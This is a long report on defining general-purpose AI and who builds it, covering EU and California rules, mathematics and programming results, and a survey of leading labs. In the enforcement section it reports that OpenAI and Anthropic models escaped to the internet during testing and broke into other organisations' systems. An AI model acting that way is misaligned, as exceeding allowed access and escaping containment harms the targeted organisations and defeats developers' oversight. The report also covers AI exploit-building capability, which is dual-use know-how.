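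The rule is reasonable for deciding who should file documents, but it is a poor measure of how much an adapter has changed a model. A small amount of well-chosen training can make a large difference to one skill, as it did when researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model to play chess. The rule also does not depend on whether the adaptation made the model broader or narrower. An adapter could use half the original compute to turn a general-purpose model into a specialist in tax law. The one-third rule would indicate that the adapter was a provider, and the Commission would then have to ask whether the result was still general-purpose.

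### The Safety Report and California's SB 53

Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, along with Evo 2 and CellFM, which work with biological data. It adds that a model trained to predict protein structure can also help to find where small molecules bind to proteins, or to design cyclic peptides (short, ring-shaped chains of amino acids).

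AlphaFold 3 does not meet the EU's criterion, regardless of how much compute went into it, because it does not generate language, pictures or video. Evo 2 is slightly harder to classify because it generates DNA sequences, which are strings of letters. But nobody can use those letters to draft a contract or explain an idea, so the Commission's reason for singling out language does not apply. Either model could still qualify as an exception if the Commission decided that it showed "significant generality". The EU's approach seems better for sorting organisations, since it comes closer to counting the fields a model covers than the tasks it performs.

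Bengio and colleagues also have a separate category for robotics and navigation systems. The EU's criterion would include those that can also generate language and exclude those that produce only movements. This exclusion may become a real gap if robots learn to do a wide range of physical work, because most people would call a machine general if it could cook, clean and repair a bicycle.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, first tests for breadth and then adds a much higher compute threshold. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition has no numerical threshold, and it depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do, whereas the European definition focuses on what the finished model can do.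 A speech transcriber would not qualify because it isn't designed for general output.

Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or begun to train such a model. The law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

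California law therefore does name a kind of organisation, the "frontier developer", and a laboratory can qualify before it has a product. But the threshold is 1,000 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and ten times its threshold for systemic risk, so a company could train a model that writes, translates and programs well and still fall far below it. The label suits the few companies training the largest models, but it was not meant to cover everyone building general-purpose AI.

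### Who has signed the code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that do not sign the code have the same legal duties, but they must show another way that they meet them and can expect more questions.

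Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026, but by September there were 21, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The September list had one new signatory and lacked eight of the earlier ones, none of them a well-known developer. Elon Musk's xAI is not among the 21, because it signed only the chapter on safety and security.

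The September list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. It also includes the image-generator developer Black Forest Labs, the business-software company ServiceNow and the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb. Meta is missing. It refused to sign in 2025, arguing that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet reported. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers are missing too.

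The list would therefore be a bad guide to who is building general-purpose AI. It leaves out several companies that train very capable general-purpose models and includes others that few people would think of as AI laboratories. A signature shows that a company expects to have duties under the Act, or at least wants to be seen to comply. Meta's absence is evidence of a disagreement with Brussels, not of how broad its models are.

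### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That summer the Commission also introduced a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that want to report the provider of a model they use (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions.

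The AI Office nevertheless sent formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, these showed that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose and whether they carried systemic risk. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, such as how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. That figure alone exceeds the number of signatories to the code, which suggests that the Commission sees the field as considerably wider than the code's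 list.

The EU's test still depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They point out that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The worry is fair for a system built on thresholds, because outsiders usually cannot see how many chips a company used or for how long.

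The most serious cases so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had reached the internet during testing and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked them for details in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

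These incidents may test the definition. Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses for research before placing them on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers such escapes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far. The Commission's own guidelines give it some support, because they say that a model's life begins with its main pretraining run and that providers should assess systemic risks from then on. If the sceptics are right, a model could do almost any kind of office work, and break into other companies' computers, without yet being a "general-purpose AI model" in European law.

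## General models in specialist work: mathematics and programming

In mathematics and programming, a laboratory's best-known results no longer reliably show whether it is building general-purpose or specialised AI. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two purpose-built systems to tackle olympiad mathematics. A year later, general-purpose language models did better, and in 2026 such models began to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. In other fields, such as weather forecasting, specialised systems still lead.

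### How broad training produces specialist skill

Pretraining gives a model wide but uneven knowledge. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, pretrained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so the usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹², or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much text is bound to contain number-theory textbooks, programming manuals and online discussions of both subjects. Training on it exposes a model to most of the ideas that a specialist uses, but the model applies them unreliably.

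Reinforcement learning then improves particular skills. It is easiest to use on enormous numbers of problems when a computer can mark the answers, for example by running each of the model's many attempts at a programming problem against a set of tests.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training a model to reason can improve its programming. The researchers simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete. GPT-4o, a general model that does not reason at length before answering, earned a rating of 808, in the 11th percentile of competitors. The o1 model, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step, earned 1,673, in the 89th percentile.

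This kind of training rewards the result, so a model can develop useful habits that nobody designed, such as splitting a problem into parts or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Some of these gains carry over to other kinds of task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised the model's scores on two written tests of academic knowledge. The same team found that adding human-designed examples of visual work during fine-tuning made the model generalise less well.

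A trained model can also do more with more time and better tools. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or run its own code and correct the errors. A developer can let it make hundreds of attempts and pick the best. OpenAI found that o1's scores in competitive mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing power per question.

A developer can train one model in many fields at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", with gains in every one. So a developer can add a speciality to a general model without building a specialised one.

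"The skill came from general training" could mean that the model picked up the skill from other fields without ever practising it, or that the developer included practice in the relevant field along with practice in hundreds of others. The Kimi K2.5 result is evidence that some transfer happens, but the best-known successes in mathematics and programming also involved a great deal of practice in those fields.

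### The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, each worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. They must write full proofs, so a lucky guess earns few points.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the results of two specialised systems. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combined a language model with the method behind AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. During training, Lean accepted or rejected each proof.

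AlphaGeometry 2 solved only geometry problems. It paired a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that uses fixed rules to work out what follows from the known facts about a diagram. When the engine could not find a proof, the language model proposed an extra point or line that might help. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system could solve 84 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 54 per cent for its predecessor.

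Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold for gold was 29, according to McKay's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*. But the systems did not compete under contest conditions, because human experts first had to translate the problems into formal language (VentureBeat, *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*) and the computation took days (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google AI Cracks Gold at Maths Olympiad with Gemini Deep Think*).

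In 2025 Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, in the International Mathematical Olympiad, using a mode called Deep Think that explores several solutions in parallel. Like the contestants, it worked from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the limit of 4.5 hours a day. It scored 35 points, exactly the mark needed for gold that year. OpenAI also scored 35, with what Scientific American describes as a "general-purpose reasoning model". Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

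The improvement from 28 to 35 points is equivalent to one extra problem, and the exams were different, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the general models were better at mathematics. The change in method is more informative. In 2024 Google DeepMind needed one system for geometry, another for everything else, and people to translate the questions. A year later a single model did all of this within the time limit for student contestants.

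Google's entry still differed from an ordinary chatbot. Willison calls it a "custom research model", and Google DeepMind had given it extra training on mathematical reasoning and proofs, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some general hints about olympiad questions. The specialised systems already relied heavily on general AI, since AlphaGeometry 2 used the Gemini architecture for its language model. The comparison supports the fairly modest claim that a general model with plenty of mathematical preparation could replace separate systems built for mathematics.

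Classifying laboratories by their achievements can be misleading. Judged by its olympiad entries, Google DeepMind would count as a builder of specialised AI in 2024 and of general-purpose AI in 2025, although it was training Gemini, a general-purpose model, throughout.

### Programming contests: o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI ran a closer comparison in programming, because it could give both models the same problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics is the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest. In 2024, contestants had ten hours to solve six problems worth 600 points in total, and could submit up to 50 attempts at each.

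To prepare a model called o1-ioi, OpenAI took o1 and continued its reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. They divided each problem into the subtasks for which the contest awards points, and had the model write 10,000 solutions to each subtask.
2. The model generated 256 random test inputs, and the engineers' software grouped together all the programs that gave identical outputs on them.
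3. The software scored each group, with penalties for failed tests. The engineers had tuned the scoring on problems from earlier contests.
4. It then submitted the best candidates, beginning with the hardest subtasks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. A gold medal required roughly 360. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. When the researchers later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362. The model had evidently written many good solutions that the procedure did not select.

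OpenAI then tried o3, a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning, without a procedure designed for the contest. OpenAI gave it each complete problem, collected 1,024 solutions and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, enough for gold.

| Model | What OpenAI added | Codeforces rating | 2024 olympiad score, 50 submissions per problem |
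|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning in general | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | More practice in programming and a hand-designed selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | Much more reinforcement learning | 2,724 | 395.64 |

On difficult problems, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program that was likely to be right, then compared that program's answers with those of its faster one. This resembles the engineers' method of comparing outputs, but *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3's method "emerged" from training without anyone specifying it.

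The comparison is better evidence about hand-made procedures than about narrow models, because both contestants were fundamentally general language models. On Codeforces, the extra training in programming raised o1-ioi's rating to 1,807, only 134 points above o1's, while the selection procedure added another 407. Most of o1-ioi's specialisation was therefore in software that people had written for one type of contest, rather than in the model itself.

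The two also differ in ways that complicate the comparison. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version that took the olympiad test had learned from more recent data, although that data ended before the contest. OpenAI ran o3 on the problems after the contest and did not report how it would have scored with o1-ioi's procedure, or how o1 would have scored with o3's training budget. We also don't know how much of o3's reinforcement learning consisted of programming. However, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on a set of 500 real software faults, where OpenAI used no specialised strategy for any of the models, which suggests that the improvement was not confined to contests.

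Hand-made procedures remained useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Nvidia reached the gold standard on the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose open-weight model from OpenAI. Their method, which is similar to the one used for o1-ioi, generates many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. A small company can thus get specialist results by building good software around a model that someone else trained, though the next general model may make that software unnecessary.

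### Mathematical research in 2026

Olympiad organisers choose problems that have known solutions and that a gifted teenager can finish in a few hours, but research problems carry no such guarantee. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared shortly before GPT-6 Astra, describes new results in areas from coding theory to group theory. An internal version of Astra found them, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. The results are unusually direct evidence of a general model doing specialist work, because Astra is the same general-purpose model that OpenAI showed filling in a tax form.

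On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model. They reported progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the reported progress covers roughly one in eleven. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

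The model worked with very little human direction once it had its problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that most problems came with a single prompt. People were still needed afterwards. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Lean would reject a proof with such a mistake, but according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), only about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

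The October manuscripts outnumber the August results but are weaker evidence of generality, because nobody outside OpenAI can test the model on unrelated work, such as a tax form, or find out how much extra mathematics training it received.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved far more human guidance. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was for many mathematicians the most famous open problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding the work towards a similar situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

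Alpöge says he has little mastery of one of the areas of mathematics on which the proof depends, so Claude supplied expertise that he lacked. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November, when the generalised version of the hypothesis was also proved. The work therefore drew on AI-generated mathematics from one company, a model from another and a specialist who knew which ideas might fit together.

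Alpöge released the proof in Lean before he had fully mastered it. It ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled every file at the University of Waterloo, confirmed that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through a second, independently written checking program. He found no errors.

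AlphaProof also used Lean, so some of the specialist tools of 2024 were still in use, but now by general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic got these results without becoming mathematics companies, and the organisations doing frontier mathematics in 2026 overlapped heavily with those building general-purpose AI.

Some people expect the same to happen in other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This is a forecast, but limiting it to testable work makes sense, because reinforcement learning works best when results can be clearly marked right or wrong. A proof in Lean is either valid or not, while legal advice and management decisions are much harder to assess.

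### Taking hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A different sort of evidence comes from Moonshot, which tried to leave a skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. As post-training went on, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the model with a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

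The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on everything succeeded in 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model in 81 per cent. The released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had succeeded in 33.3 per cent.

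The new model was 48 points better than K3 after the removal and would have been 57 points better without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. British and American government testers had independently found K3 to be well behind the leaders at hacking. In their simulated attack on a company's network, described by NIST, the American standards institute, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

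The most likely explanation is that hacking is largely programming. Someone who can read a lot of unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it behaves and patiently test that theory has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw in it. If Moonshot improved those skills in its model, the model would get better at hacking even if its training included no hacking.

But the experiment does not show that the skill arose without specialist training. By Maier's account, the removal covered mid-training and reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it probably kept whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Maier also writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that its training included security tasks. And the effect of the removal looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

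It is also a single comparison of two closely related skills, so it gives little reason to expect that practice in programming would make a model good at forecasting rain. It does suggest that a developer will find it difficult to remove one speciality from a general model while keeping closely related ones.

### Weather, protein structure and chess

Weather forecasting has gone in nearly the opposite direction from mathematics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned only from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this to forecast up to ten days ahead. It was more accurate than the main conventional forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. A year later, DeepMind's GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts,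 beat the Centre's equivalent on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

These contests compared specialised AI with physics-based simulations. Each six-hour step in GraphCast's forecast consists of more than 200 million numbers, covering temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at a million points around the globe. A language model, which generates one token at a time, would be far too slow at this even if its predictions were accurate. This is why no language models took part. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, some 27,000 times fewer than Kimi K2.

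AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from the sequence of its building blocks, won the field's blind test, CASP, by a wide margin in 2020. Many of the leading entries in the 2024 round still built on AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment, and from related sequences across many species, which give clues about which parts of a protein touch. A language model may have been trained on thousands of papers about a protein, but those papers rarely contain the position of every atom.

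None of the general models in the *ChessArena* games could beat even an amateur-level chess program. This is harder to explain, because the reasoning given for mathematics implies that they should be superb at chess. Moves are easy to write as text, the internet is full of chess books, and a computer can tell who has won.

Part of the reason is that Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, and reasoning in words is much slower. Developers' priorities probably matter too, since a company selling a general model has little reason to spend computing power on chess when Stockfish is free. The type of network does not prevent strong play. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, solely on chess positions that Stockfish had evaluated. With 270 million parameters and no searching ahead, it reached grandmaster level in fast online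 games against humans.

In all three fields, the specialised systems have a precise measure of success to train on and a large supply of data made for the purpose, whether from weather stations, laboratories or the program's own games. Mathematics and programming also have good measures of success, so the difference seems to be how much of the work consists of reading, writing and reasoning in symbols that people also use. Programming is mostly work of this kind, while a weather forecast is a calculation over a vast table of numbers, and very little writing about the weather helps with it.

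Broad training can help within such a field. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, was first trained on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. This is the same method of pretraining and fine-tuning, but Aurora still can't write a sentence, and it is specialised when judged by the number of fields it covers.

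General models can be useful to a meteorologist or a biologist without outperforming specialised systems, because they can run a specialised program as a tool and interpret its output, much as o3 ran its own code. The two kinds of AI can therefore coexist, sometimes in the same company, as they do at Google. A specialised firm's commercial position depends heavily on its field. A weather company can compete using a model far smaller than those of the leading laboratories, whereas a mathematics firm such as Axiom Math competes directly with Claude and OpenAI's models.

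## The companies that train the leading general-purpose models

In December 2026 the most capable general-purpose models on sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from all the main developers, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's newest model leads 73 others with 65 points. In mid-November the firm ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above the original GPT-6 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind on 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

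Meta, the owner of Facebook, and thirteen other established companies also train general-purpose models. Some are a few months behind the leaders, and others are much further behind.

| Company | Main model or family | Pretrains its own? | Open weights? | Stated goal, in its own words | Other main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | No, except gpt-oss | "ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) … benefits all of humanity" (2018) | None |
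| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | No | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (2023) | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 | Yes | Gemma yes, Gemini no | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" (2024) | Search, advertising, cloud computing |
| xAI | Grok | Yes | Older versions | "understand the true nature of the universe" (2023) | SpaceX's rockets and satellites |
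| Microsoft | MAI | Yes, and also uses OpenAI's | Some smaller models | "working towards Humanist Superintelligence" (2025) | Software, cloud computing |
| Amazon | Ergo | Yes | Yes | "one of the most important things we're working on" (2026) | Retail, cloud computing |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 | Yes | Yes | "transforming advanced AI into an open platform" (2025) | Chips |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Yes | Many, but not the Max models | "propel us closer to achieving AGI" (about 2025) | Retail, cloud computing |
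| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 | Yes | Yes | "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" (2023) | None, but its parent is a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | "Seeking the optimal conversion from energy to intelligence" (2025) | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Yes | "inspiring the development of AGI to benefit humanity" (2025) | None |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Yes | A few | "crafting the industry's most advanced AI foundation models" (2025) | TikTok, Douyin |
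| Tencent | Hunyuan | Yes | Some | "Value for Users, Tech for Good" (2019) | Games, WeChat |
| Baidu | ERNIE | Yes | Some | "make the complicated world simpler through technology" (2017) | Search, driverless taxis |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Yes | "make frontier AI ubiquitous" (2024) | None |
| Cohere | Command | Yes | Many | "scale intelligence to serve humanity" (2024) | None |

The quotations are different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's comes from its charter and Anthropic's from its legal purpose. DeepSeek's is a slogan, Amazon's is a spokesman's reply to a journalist, and Tencent's and Baidu's are mottos for businesses that existed long before their language models.

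Open-weight models are also less open than they may appear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can adapt these models but could not repeat their training.

### The American companies

OpenAI and Anthropic sell very little apart from their models, and both are growing extraordinarily fast. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at over $40 billion a year, up from $13 billion twelve months before. They cite a report that Anthropic had reached $65 billion by the end of July, having started 2025 at $1 billion. (These are "run rates", which extend recent revenue to a full year.)

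These companies spend much of their money on computing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

Google differs from its competitors in owning most of what it needs to build and distribute its models. It designs AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, runs them in its own data centres, and puts its Gemini models into its search engine, email and phones. Its AI arm, Google DeepMind, also builds specialised systems, such as weather and protein models.

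xAI, the maker of Grok, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. It has trained at least one of the seven models with the highest known training compute, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Our World in Data published in December. Yet when Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of its index in October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the top six places. A great deal of computing power had evidently not been enough to put Grok among them.

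Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and for years it built its AI products mainly on OpenAI's models. Its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI on its own until an agreement in October 2025 removed that limit. Microsoft then worked more seriously on its own MAI models, which it had begun releasing a few months earlier.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every other company in the table. It gives away its Nemotron models, which makes commercial sense because every company that adapts or runs them needs chips. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a general-purpose model, though far less capable than the leading ones.

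Amazon changed course more sharply than any of the others in 2026. It had set up an AGI division in 2023 to build the models for its future products. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that by June 2026 the executive in charge, Peter DeSantis, had conceded that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap in a year. Amazon cut jobs in the division in July, but a spokesman said large models remained "one of the most important things we're working on" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*).

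The cuts were part of a consolidation in which Amazon was winding down most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single new one, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). 李 reports in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that Amazon closed its AGI Lab, which was less than two years old, and stopped developing four Nova models, including its image and video generators. Amazon moved engineers and computing power to a frontier-model team under the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel.

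The result was Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon (2026) announced on 1 December. Ergo is a general-purpose model, although Amazon advertises it for software engineering and multi-step work by AI agents. Amazon also tested it on scientific research and office work, and in one demonstration it sorted a weekend's customer emails.

Amazon seems to have used the term AGI less as it became more serious about building a leading general model. Its announcement of Ergo is signed "Amazon Frontier Model Research". DeSantis's title now refers to "foundational AI models" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*), though some press coverage still describes him as running an artificial general intelligence unit (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*).

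### The Chinese companies, Mistral and Cohere

China's seven companies fall roughly into two groups. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai exist mainly to build models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies that use their models in their own apps and, to varying degrees, sell access through their cloud businesses.

Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail the leading models, using a second Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

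By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best model on sale anywhere, and the best American open-weight model is about six months behind. Neither gap is unusual. DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, was 130 days behind when it came out. But Raschka compares only public models, and the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores privately earlier.

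Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes GLM-5, which more than doubled the size of the company's main model. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which, like Kimi, is a general model that has become good at specialist work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

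DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, so it has had less need than most companies to earn money from its models. ByteDance's Doubao is one of China's most widely used chatbots. Other companies and researchers often build on Alibaba's Qwen models. For example, researchers taught a small Qwen model to play chess.

The Chinese companies lag most in revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The gap in capability is three months, so it is better not to rely on one measure when comparing the companies.

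Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, are the main Western developers outside the United States. Both sell chiefly to businesses and governments, and both let customers run models on their own computers, which appeals to banks and ministries that don't want to send their documents to an American company. One of Cohere's founders, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the transformer paper.

### How a change of tests reorders the models

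The ranking of the models depends heavily on who chose the tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given it 55 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than the leader. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, which gave Kimi 46 points and GPT-6 Astra 57, although neither model had changed.

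The new version gives equal weight to office work, programming, science, and a mixture of general knowledge and reasoning. It adds a test of scientific research tasks and a harder test of programming, and 60 per cent of the index now uses questions or answers that the public cannot see. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, even by accident. So Kimi may have fallen because the old tests overstated its ability, or because the new ones cover work it is weaker at.

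Amazon's comparison of Ergo with its rivals supports the second explanation, at least for science. The table below gives scores for seven of the models on four public tests. Amazon ran some of the tests itself and took other results from independent leaderboards.

| Model | DeepSWE (programming) | Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | AutomationBench-AA (business tasks) | GDPval-AA 1.0 (office documents) |
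|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 76.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 35.7 | 73.3 | 89.0 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 21.3 | 70.0 | 86.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 | 62.2 | 87.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 3.1 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 78.7 |

The models' scores for office documents are so close that the test no longer separates them, and someone who needed only that kind of work could reasonably conclude that Mistral's model was as good as Anthropic's. But Anthropic's model completed more than 20 times as many long research tasks as Mistral's.

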